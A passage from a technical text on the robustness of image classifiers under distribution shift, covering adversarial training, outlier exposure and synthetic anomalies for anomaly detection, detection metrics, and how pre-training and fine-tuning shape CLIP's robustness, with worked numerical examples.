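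On ImageNet, with 50 reference images per class, the measure gave most of the 30 kinds of corruption lower threat scores than changes that turn one class into another. Limits on the largest change to any pixel value could not separate the corruptions from the class changes. Severe fog, frost and snow still tended to get high threat scores.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust ImageNet models against attacks that could change each value by up to 16/255. When they also excluded changes with too high a threat, accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32% for the best model and from 4% to 17% for another. Part of this gain may come from a weaker attack, since they ran a standard attack and then moved its results into the permitted set. An attack designed for the new limit might lower accuracy.

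### Training data and model size

More training data might reduce the need to train against worst-case perturbations. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured attack success, the share of images that a model classifies correctly at first but gets wrong after a change. The changes were random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, added objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic renditions.

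Attack success was 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. However, larger models usually have more training data. When both effects were estimated together, the benefit of ten times the data shrank to 0.46 points, while the benefit of ten times the parameters was still 12.5 points.

The team also concludes that careful data selection matters more than volume. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close after training on about 155 times as many images from the web. The joint formula predicts a rate of about 20% for a model with DINOv2-G's size and data volume, so something else accounts for the ten-point difference. It could be curation, but DINOv2 also differs from the other models in its design and training method. To isolate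 the effect of curation, someone would have to train the same model on curated and uncurated sets of the same size.

None of the paper's attacks used the model's gradients to search for a harmful change, so despite its title, it isn't evidence about worst-case perturbations. By the definitions used here, most of the attacks count as corruptions, and the artistic renditions count as natural shift. The distinction matters because standard CLIP learned from about 400 million images, yet its accuracy still fell to 4.0% under tiny worst-case changes.

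Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial training, which found that robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with more data and larger models but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images with geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes and rotations, but not to masks in new colours. This fits the finding by Mintun and colleagues that augmentation mainly helps against corruptions that resemble it.

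### Transfer to natural shift

There is a good theoretical reason to expect some transfer. In the earlier example of a classifier that had fitted wrong labels, a shift that moved 1,000 nuisance features by 0.1 each lowered the score by 5. An attacker who could change each feature by up to 0.1 could lower the score by the same amount. Adversarial training with that limit would therefore have reduced the weights on those features, and the shift would have lowered the score less.

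Adversarial training should also help against corruptions within the perturbation limit used in training. For example, a model that gives the right answer for every one-character edit will also give it for any one-character typing error. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made image networks more robust to noise and many kinds of blur.

But many natural shifts change a few strong features by a large amount. If cows usually stand on grass, the model can keep relying on the background after adversarial training, because tiny pixel changes can't turn grass into sand. Adversarial training may even increase this reliance if the animal's shape depends on finer details that an attacker can disturb.

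Tests of adversarial training on natural data are mostly discouraging. In the video tests by Taori and colleagues, it raised effective robustness but made ResNet-50 models less accurate on the worst frames. Yin and colleagues found that it made networks perform worse on foggy images. On clean satellite images, Nie and colleagues found that a medium-sized CLIP scored 42.9%, compared with 16.5% and 12.6% for versions adversarially fine-tuned with TeCoA and FARE. Some of that loss may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet rather than from the adversarial perturbations, but the comparison can't separate the two because it doesn't include a copy fine-tuned on unaltered photographs.

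The lost clean accuracy is also hard to make up for under shift. On the baseline used earlier to illustrate effective robustness, a model with CLIP's clean accuracy of 76.7% would score about 63% under shift, and one with TeCoA's 60.3% would score about 44%. TeCoA would need 18 points of effective robustness to close that gap, while the video models gained 6.7 on average.

Adversarial training is most useful when someone is likely to search for inputs that make the model fail, as spammers do, and when the perturbation limit used in training matches the changes they can make. A hospital that expects a new scanner has less reason to use adversarial training. It should compare the accuracy of an adversarially trained model and a normally trained one on images from that scanner before accepting a loss of accuracy on clean images.

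## Training on anomalies so that a model flags unfamiliar inputs

Augmentation and adversarial training aim to make a model label changed inputs correctly, but some inputs fit none of the model's labels. If an object detector has labels only for cars, pedestrians and stop signs, any label it gives a moose is wrong. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a detector trained on street scenes making this mistake with high confidence. Flagging the object as unfamiliar would be more useful, because the car could then slow down or a person could check.

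An anomaly detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's uncertainty, which is high when even the most likely class has a low probability. But ordinary training does not penalise confidence on inputs unlike the training data. Anomaly augmentation adds abnormal examples to training so that the model learns to flag them.

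### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual loss:

loss(f(x), y) + λ · H(U, f(x′))

Here x is a normal training example with label y, and x′ is an outlier. H is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction p and the uniform distribution U, which gives all K classes the same probability:

H(U, p) = −(1/K) · (ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)

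With three classes, a confident prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on an outlier gives a loss of −(ln 0.9 + 2 ln 0.05)/3, or about 2.03. The uniform prediction gives the minimum loss, ln 3, or about 1.10. Training therefore pushes predictions on outliers towards equal probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, which hardly affected classification accuracy.

The training outliers came from large auxiliary datasets. For CIFAR-10, the source was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, with the pictures that also appear in CIFAR removed. The test anomalies came from other datasets, so the network had to generalise to outliers unlike those in its training data. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could also flag emojis.

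The training outliers have to be varied. A network trained with noise-distorted images as its outliers memorised what the noise looked like and detected new anomalies no better than before.

### Measuring detection

The usual summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, which is the AUC from earlier sections, computed with anomalies as the positive cases. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies.

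Hendrycks and colleagues measured both, before and after outlier exposure:

| Normal images | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Other researchers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. Du and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, and report the share of anomalies that also pass. "Miss rate" is a clearer name for this share.

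The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different values. Suppose the scores are Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for normal inputs, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for anomalies. The AUROC is 91%. A threshold of −0.29 catches 95% of anomalies but flags 61% of normal inputs. A threshold of 1.64 passes 95% of normal inputs but misses 25% of anomalies. The same detector therefore has an FPR95 of 61% or 25%, depending on which definition a paper uses.

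### When anomalies are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, which is better than any result in the table. If one input in 1,000 is abnormal, 100,000 inputs include 100 anomalies and 99,900 normal inputs. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than about 0.1% of normal inputs.

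AUROC and FPR95 don't reveal this problem because neither depends on how common anomalies are. Precision does depend on it, but test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of anomalies than a deployed system would receive. Hendrycks and colleagues used one anomaly for every five normal examples. At that ratio, 79% of the same detector's alarms would be actual anomalies.

A detector with 2% precision can still be useful if a quick second check follows each alarm, because only about one in 19,000 of the inputs it doesn't flag is abnormal. But a person who has to inspect every flagged image will probably stop looking carefully.

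### Making outliers from a network's features

Real outliers take work to collect, and someone has to check that none of them belong to the normal classes. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) creates them from the network's own features, the list of numbers just before its last layer:

1. For each class, calculate the mean of the features. Estimate their spread from all classes together.
2. Treat each class as a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution) and draw random points from it.
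3. Keep only the points with very low probability, near the edge of the cloud.
4. Train the network to tell these points from real features by their energy.

Energy is calculated from the scores s₁, …, s_K that the network gives the classes before converting them to probabilities:

E = −ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Scores of 4, 0 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 96%, and so do scores of 1, −3 and −3. But the energies are −4.04 and −1.04, so energy can distinguish two inputs on which the classifier is equally confident. The second input is more likely to be flagged as unfamiliar because its energy is higher.

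Du and colleagues trained a detector on street scenes and tested it on objects from COCO, a general collection of photographs. Their method, VOS, lowered the miss rate to 44%, from 60% with the energy score alone, without reducing accuracy on known objects.

Real features may not form Gaussian clouds, and *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), or NPOS, does not assume that they do. It finds the training features that lie furthest from the others, adds random noise to them, and keeps the resulting points that are furthest from the training data. However, *OVOR* (2024) warns that some of these points can still fall among normal examples.

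Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, control both the direction and the distance used to create synthetic outliers. Their method, GCOS, starts at a class mean and moves in a direction in which normal features hardly vary. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, a step of 0.5 is very unusual, whereas it would be ordinary in a direction with a standard deviation of 2. GCOS stops where the point is more unusual than 95% to 99% of held-out normal examples. This keeps the outliers from being either trivially easy or impossible to separate from normal examples.

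They tested it on anomalies from the same field as the normal data. The table gives AUROC.

| Normal data | Anomalies | No outliers | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | Similar breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Eye scans graded for diabetic damage | Other eye diseases | 69.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Industrial products (MVTec) | Defective products | 94.9% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Digits, each in its own colour | The same digits in other colours | 85.6% | 94.7% | 99.5% |

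On the industrial products, VOS was 14.5 points worse than using no outliers, so badly placed outliers can do harm. GCOS's small lead there is uncertain. The published FPR95 figures for these three methods on MVTec are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the rate was based on only 65 images. If so, GCOS's improvement over using no outliers, from 27.7% to 23.1%, is a difference of only three images.

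### Synthetic defects for industrial inspection

Factories have many pictures of good products and few of defective ones, so inspection methods often create artificial defects for training. CutPaste, a 2021 method, cuts a patch from a normal image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. The network learns to distinguish the altered images from normal ones, which trains it to detect local irregularities.

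DRAEM, also from 2021, damages normal images with Perlin noise (a smooth random pattern) and textures from an unrelated collection (*CSE*, 2024). One part of the network restores the image to its normal appearance, and another compares the input with the restoration. According to *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024), this comparison is meant to keep the network from just learning what the artificial defects look like.

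*DSR* (Zavrtanik, 2022) attributes DRAEM's poorer restorations to overfitting to the simulated defects. DSR creates defects in the network's features rather than in the image, which makes their appearance harder to memorise and helps it detect deformed parts.

The kind of artificial defect also matters. *CutPaste* (2021) includes a test in which one CIFAR-10 class is normal and the other nine are anomalies. CutPaste reached an AUROC of 69.4%, compared with 91.3% for a network trained to recognise how an image had been rotated. On industrial defects, CutPaste did better than the rotation network. A pasted patch resembles a scratch or a stain, but training on such patches does little to help a network tell a horse from a ship. Mintun and colleagues found a similar pattern for augmentation, which helped most against corruptions that looked like it.

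### Unfamiliar objects in street scenes

Detecting an unfamiliar object on a road is especially difficult because an object detector has to draw a box around something before it can score it, and ordinary training treats every unlabelled object as background. If the detector draws no box around a sofa on the road, it can't give the sofa an anomaly score.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained an object detector to find unfamiliar objects as one additional class. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to paint them into real street photographs. Another model then checked that each object had appeared and drew a tight box around it.

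They compared the result with VOS and with a detector trained only on known classes. For the latter, they counted every detection as an unfamiliar object. Each cell gives the number of unfamiliar objects found, followed by the number of false detections.

| Training | RoadObstacle (557 objects) | RoadAnomaly (731) | LostAndFound (1,928) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 142, 144 | 445, 6,772 | 553, 3,932 |
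| VOS | 16, 17 | 291, 2,359 | 334, 921 |
| Painted outliers | 474, 471 | 419, 1,222 | 1,245, 2,565 |

VOS found only 3% of the objects on RoadObstacle, because its outliers train the network to classify bounding boxes but not to locate objects. Training with painted outliers raised this to 85%. Even so, half of the detections on RoadObstacle and two thirds of those on LostAndFound were false. These test sets were built around unusual objects, so the share of false detections would probably be higher on ordinary roads.

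The extra class also slightly reduced performance on known objects. Average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its detections are correct, fell from 40.8 to 38.8. Bicycles and trailers lost more than three points each. They are rare in the training data, and the image generator had replaced some of them with outliers.

A quarter of the painted images provided most of the benefit, raising average precision for unfamiliar objects on RoadObstacle from 12.0 to 46.4, compared with 48.7 for the full set. Removing the 20 object types that also occur in the test sets lowered the score to 47.2, while removing 20 other types lowered it to 48.3, so the detector did not just memorise the list of objects.

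Correct labels were more important. In 1,307 cases, the generator was prompted to replace a car with something unusual but produced another car. Labelling these as unfamiliar would have trained the detector to flag cars. Restoring the original images raised average precision for cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

### Inspection under changed lighting and camera position

Anomaly detectors have little room left to improve on standard inspection tests. Nguyen, Hoang and Huynh (2026), in *Statistical Non-Linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection*, report an AUROC of 99.0% on MVTec-AD. Such scores may not hold in factories, where lighting changes and cameras move.

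In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested this on products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly assigned each test image one of seven conditions: no change, darkening by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrinking by 5%, 10% or 15%. None of these changes affects whether the product is correct.

Most existing methods score an image at least partly by its distance from normal training images. Efe and Temizel instead trained a classifier to separate normal images from synthetic anomalies. For a tray with one pushpin in each compartment, a language model might generate the description "one compartment contains two pushpins", and an image editor would add the extra pin. People then checked the results. The anomaly score is the total probability that the classifier assigns to the anomaly classes.

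| Method | AUROC, unchanged images | AUROC, mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Classifier, all augmentations | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Classifier, no brightness or zoom augmentation | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The full set of augmentations included brightness changes and shrinking over the same ranges as the test, so the classifier could have scored 94.1% just because it had been trained on the test conditions. To rule this out, Efe and Temizel trained another version without those augmentations and based their claim of robustness on that version, which still lost only 0.7 points.

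A detector can lose accuracy in mixed conditions even if it works perfectly in each one. Suppose normal products score 0.1 and defective ones 0.3 in bright images, but 0.5 and 0.7 in dark images. Within each condition, every defective product scores higher than every normal one. In an even mixture, however, a normal product in a dark image scores higher than a defective one in a bright image, and AUROC falls to 75%. Separate thresholds for bright and dark images would fix this.

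Such differences between conditions accounted for 23.3 of the 34.1 points that SALAD lost. CSAD lost 22.7 of its 29.6 points because it was worse at separating good from defective products within a condition, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

These results show that the existing detectors are fragile, but not why the classifier is robust. Efe and Temizel used the other methods' released models and did not retrain them with stronger augmentation. Their classifier started from a powerful pre-trained network and still trained on blurred and noisy images. The darkening was artificial and lacked the sensor noise of a real dark photograph. Where lighting and camera position are tightly controlled, CSAD is still more accurate.

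### Learning the difference between datasets

A detector trained on outliers from another dataset may learn to recognise which dataset an input came from. If the normal examples are hospital X-rays and the outliers are holiday photographs, the network can separate them by colour. It will then fail to flag an X-ray of an unfamiliar disease and may flag a normal X-ray from a scanner with a different tint.

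*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as overfitting to the covariate shift between datasets. It adds that outliers from the web often include normal classes. If a cat classifier trains on web pictures as outliers, some will show cats, and the outlier term will lower the classifier's confidence on them.

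The method uses the energy score to sort a mixed, unlabelled collection of images. It adds those with clearly low energy to the normal training data, treats those with clearly high energy as outliers, and discards the rest. The network then trains on normal and abnormal objects from the same source, so it can no longer rely on the source alone to tell them apart.

### Outliers with a familiar background

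Shortcuts also affect anomaly detection. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks on Waterbirds and then showed them landscapes without birds. The networks labelled 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

When 90% of the training birds were on their usual background, the networks missed 74% of the empty landscapes. They still missed 60% when background and bird were unrelated. The results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The correlation also made unrelated images harder to detect, raising the miss rate for pictures of house numbers from 15% to 44%.

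When the training data had a 70% correlation, a score based on distances between features missed only 0.8% of unrelated images, but it still missed 69% of the empty landscapes. Balancing the backgrounds or changing the score is therefore not enough. Adding empty landscapes to the training outliers should help, but a team would have to suspect that the background was a problem before it knew to add them.

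### Anomalies close to normal data

Unfamiliar eye diseases were the hardest anomalies in Karzanov and Detyniecki's tests. Even with GCOS, the published FPR95 was 73%. A scan with another disease looks mostly like the normal scans, and web photographs contain little that would help to tell them apart.

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes outliers for this case by mixing the features of two normal examples from different classes. In a well-trained network, the class means lie at about the same distance from a common centre and point in widely different directions. With ten evenly spread classes, the midpoint between two means is only two thirds as far from the centre as the means are. BootOOD adds a small network that learns to recognise this shorter distance, so the classifier doesn't have to become less confident near its own classes.

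Wang and colleagues report results competitive with outlier exposure, without using real outliers. But a real new class does not have to lie between two known ones. For example, mixing cat and dog features may produce something like a fox, but probably not a rabbit.

### Tolerating harmless shift while flagging novelty

Anomaly augmentation trains a model to react to the kind of change that label-preserving augmentation trains it to ignore. For example, CutPaste treats an image with a pasted patch as defective, while CutMix treats it as a mixture of known classes.

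Using the same kind of image for both purposes gives the model contradictory targets. Suppose a classifier with three classes trains on foggy cats labelled "cat", and equally often meets the same images as outliers with λ = 0.5. The combined loss is lowest when it gives "cat" a probability of

(1 + λ/3) / (1 + λ) = 0.78

The model is then less confident about foggy cats than it should be, but still too confident to flag them reliably.

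Whether a change is harmless depends on the task, so no training method can settle it. Karzanov and Detyniecki wanted the model in the coloured-digit test to flag a familiar digit in a new colour, whereas Sanyal and colleagues wanted their model to classify digits correctly when the colours changed. Both aims are reasonable, but a team has to choose between them before it can say whether a model's response is an error.

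Efe and Temizel made similar choices in designing their test. They darkened images because brightening can turn pale parts white and make them disappear. They shrank images because enlarging them can push a part out of the frame, making a good product look as if it is missing that part.

A system may need to flag a change in its inputs even when the correct label stays the same. For example, the satellite-image classifiers that Lehmann and colleagues tested were nearly useless under heavy cloud, although the land below had not changed. If labelled examples from an expected condition show that the model still works there, the training data should include both normal and abnormal examples from that condition. If the model fails there, the system should flag the condition itself.

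It also helps to score unfamiliar objects and poor image quality separately, because they call for different responses. For example, a car should brake for a moose on the road, while a dirty lens needs cleaning. Both scores apply to one input at a time, so a drift alarm is also needed to detect gradual change across many inputs.

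## Choosing and fine-tuning a pre-trained model

Many teams fine-tune a model that someone else has trained on broad data, using their own examples. The result can be much more robust than a model trained from scratch (from random weights), or no more robust at all. This depends largely on whether the pre-training data covered conditions missing from the team's own data.

### What the starting weights decide

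Cohen-Wang and colleagues first study logistic regression, where they can prove what pre-training contributes. Logistic regression gives each input value a weight and predicts one class if the weighted sum is positive and the other if it is negative. With labels y of +1 and −1, training minimises

ln(1 + exp(−y₁ · w·x₁)) + … + ln(1 + exp(−yₙ · w·xₙ))

Suppose that all the training inputs lie in a subspace, such as a line through the origin of a plane, and that this loss has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then converges to

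final weights = w* + the part of the initial weights at right angles to the subspace

where w* lies in the subspace and depends only on the training data. The reason is that each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so training never changes the part of the weights at right angles to it. Inside the subspace the loss has only one minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

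Suppose a model distinguishes cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two cues, body shape and eye reflection. Body shape is +1 or −1 by day and matches the class in 90% of photographs. Eye reflection shows only at night, so its value is 0 in every daytime photograph. If all the training photographs are from daytime, training sets the weight on body shape to ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and leaves the weight on eye reflection at its initial value.

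| | Random start | Pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | (0.3, −1.5) | (1.0, 2.0) |
| Final weights | (2.20, −1.5) | (2.20, 2.0) |
| Score for a typical cat by day, with cues (1, 0) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Score for a cat at night, with cues (0.5, 1) | −0.40 | 3.10 |

The two models give the same score to every daytime photograph, so they perform identically on any daytime test. At night, only the pre-trained model recognises the cat. But if the shift instead affects body shape in daytime photographs, so that it matches the class only 10% of the time, both models fall to 10% accuracy. The pre-trained weight on the second cue doesn't help, because that cue is still 0.

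The subspace can combine several cues. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the shape and background cues always agree, and the data determine only the sum of their weights. A pre-trained model that gives shape more weight than background will still do so after fine-tuning. Once the data include a few cows on sand, they determine both weights, and in this simple setting the initial weights no longer affect the result.

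Deep networks also change their features during training, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It does suggest the hypothesis that pre-training helps with inputs the training source could not have produced (an out-of-support shift) but not with a change in how often familiar inputs occur (an in-support shift).

### Tints, flips and sketches

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used four altered versions of ImageNet to measure the effective robustness of two fine-tuned pre-trained networks, CLIP and AugReg. Effective robustness is the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. The baseline was a network of the same design trained from scratch.

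| Shift | Training images | Test images | Gain from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint (in-support) | Half have a colour tint that matches their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies (in-support) | 500 of the 1,000 classes supply 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | Close to zero |
| New tint (out-of-support) | No tint | Random tint | Substantial |
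| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The gain under the misleading tint stayed near zero for most strengths of the correlation, but was higher when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Few training images then contradicted the shortcut, so the shift was close to an out-of-support one, as in the example where cows almost never stand on sand. Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly interpret the finding by Tu and colleagues (2020) that pre-trained language models resist some spurious correlations because they generalise better from a few counterexamples.

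Results on natural shifts were more mixed. The team compared 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pre-trained models did far better than expected on sketches. On the repeat of the ImageNet collection, however, none gained more than 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images.

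To test whether unfamiliar inputs accounted for the gains, they divided each shifted test set into images that could have come from ImageNet and images that could not. Pre-training helped much more with the second group, both on sketches and on a collection of paintings, cartoons and sculptures, even after they reweighted the images so that the two groups were equally difficult for ordinary models. However, only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as ImageNet-like. If a model gets half of those right, its accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a small gain on them would be hard to detect.

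On the test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection process, pre-training hardly helped with either familiar-looking or unfamiliar-looking images. Pre-training therefore helps with unfamiliar-looking images only if their unfamiliarity causes errors. That may not have been the case here, since Recht and colleagues had suspected that this test set was simply harder.

Pre-training can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues (2022) with a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, but CIFAR-10 does not. The fine-tuned network was still highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not.

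### Correcting bias as well

If pre-training helps with new conditions and balancing helps with misleading ones, using both should correct more errors than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by classifying land use in satellite images and measuring accuracy on the region where the model performed worst. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and some regions are rare in the training data.

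Fine-tuning a pre-trained network and DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups, each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods also corrected mostly different images, which is stronger evidence than the total gain that they address different problems. But DFR used validation data from outside the training distribution, so some of its benefit may have come from seeing newer images rather than from balancing the regions.

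In a second test, on CIFAR-10, every shifted image had both a misleading tint and an unfamiliar black border. Combining pre-training with randomly tinted training images gave the highest accuracy under shift. The sets of images that the two methods corrected overlapped more than in the first test, as one would expect when every image has both problems.

A team may be able to replace its biased training set with a very small unbiased one. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and used an image editor to change blond hair to non-blond and the reverse. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, because the editor sometimes altered skin tone or eye colour. This gave 64 images in which only hair predicted the label.

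CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images had high accuracy and much better effective robustness than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, which was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. The small set contained no men, but pre-training had already supplied the variety it lacked. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also more robust than the baseline, but they needed many more examples to reach comparable accuracy and transferred less well from women to men.

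The experiment used more than 64 examples in total, because the team chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 different sets of that size. The task is also easy to edit, since software can find the hair and recolour it. It is harder to add pneumonia to an X-ray and be sure that the result is realistic. A simpler set of 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, but less well.

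### Why CLIP looked robust

Even without fine-tuning, CLIP did so well on sketches and paintings that many researchers credited it with a general ability to handle new styles. In one comparison, a version trained on about 400 million web images scored 62.9% on ImageNet photographs and 49.4% on sketches. A network trained on ImageNet that scored 68.3% on the photographs would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches.

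Fang and colleagues (2022) traced this robustness to the distribution of CLIP's training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) summarises the evidence that models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness despite different designs and training objectives, while dataset size and the use of captions played minor roles. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that mixing data from several sources gives effective robustness between those of the separate sources. For example, if one source gives 20 points on sketches and another gives 4 (invented numbers), the combined data will give a value between 4 and 20, so adding a large, poor source can lower the result.

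CLIP may generalize well because its web training images included copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in the web collection, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with an almost identical counterpart in its training data and 35% of those with the least similar counterparts.

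To measure the effect of this overlap, they compared images by the angle between their CLIP features. For each test image t, they removed every web image x for which

similarity(x, t) > similarity(z, t) for all ImageNet training images z

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 8.3 million of the 201 million images in a training set for CLIP, including the ImageNet photographs they had added, so that the remaining web data was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. CLIP trained on the remainder scored 44.8% on sketches, down from 50.2% before the removal but still about 30 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet model. They concluded that near-duplicates were not the main reason for CLIP's performance and that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features.

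They also acknowledged that their test still let the model learn how sketches look. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar dog sketches from training but left sketches of cats, cars and teapots.

### Removing a whole style

The 2024 experiment closes that gap by removing all renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images), whatever they depict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image keeps fine texture. They trained classifiers on some of these images and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images selected for each style belonged to it. They found that at least 7.9% of the images in the web collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the data from the 2023 experiment after near-duplicates were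 removed.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned test sets, each with only one style.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
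| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

The photographs-only set lacks ambiguous images as well as renditions, so comparing it with random web images can't show which absence lowered accuracy. The two mixed sets contain only clear photographs and clear renditions, and they restored the lost accuracy, so the loss came from the missing renditions. The photographs-only accuracy may be slightly too high, since a 2% error rate in the selection would leave about a million misclassified images in the training set.

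Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that the later result directly challenges the earlier one. I think the two measurements are compatible, but the 2023 conclusion needs narrowing. CLIP does not need to train on a dog sketch like the one in the test, so it isn't merely relying on copies. But it does need to train on many renditions to approach its usual accuracy on them. The 2023 paper attributed CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training data, but that data included renditions, a style that was supposed to be new to the model in the test.

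This also affects how to interpret Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that pre-training helps with extrapolation. Sketches were new relative to the ImageNet photographs used for fine-tuning, but probably not relative to the web images used for pre-training. Much of the extrapolation may therefore depend on conditions that were already in the pre-training data. Pre-training could not help in this way with a hospital scanner that appears in neither dataset.

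Pre-training on sketches is not a drawback if the task is to classify sketches, but the model's score on sketches is not evidence that it will cope with unfamiliar styles. Li and colleagues raised the same problem about corruptions, which, like sketches, are common in web images.

The experiment also suggests that adding some data in the missing style would help. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learn from photographs transfers. The paper gives the best mixture as one to three photographs per rendition in its text, but reverses the ratio in a figure caption.

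### How fine-tuning damages useful features

Even when a model's pre-training data cover the right conditions, fine-tuning it on narrower data can undo part of the benefit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that models without fine-tuning, or with only the last layer retrained, are frequently more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, though usually less accurate on data like those used for fine-tuning. To explain this, they cite Kumar and colleagues (2022), who argue that full fine-tuning distorts the pre-trained features.

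A small network with the two cues from the earlier example shows how this can happen. Let the network first combine the day cue x₁ and the night cue x₂ into one feature, then multiply that feature by a last-layer weight v:

score = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Pre-training has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the correct last-layer weight for the new task is also 1. The team replaces the last layer with a new one that starts at v = 0, then fine-tunes on daytime photographs, where x₂ is always 0.

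Training now changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. With a squared loss and very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant during training, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. But b₂ stays at 1, because no training example involves the night cue. The network's daytime predictions are perfect, but it now gives the day cue 27% more weight than the night cue, whereas pre-training had weighted them equally.

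For a cat at night with a misleading day cue of −1 and a night cue of 1.1, the pre-trained feature with the correct last layer gives a score of 0.1, which correctly predicts a cat. After fine-tuning, the score is 0.79 · (−1.27 + 1.1) = −0.13, so the network predicts a dog.

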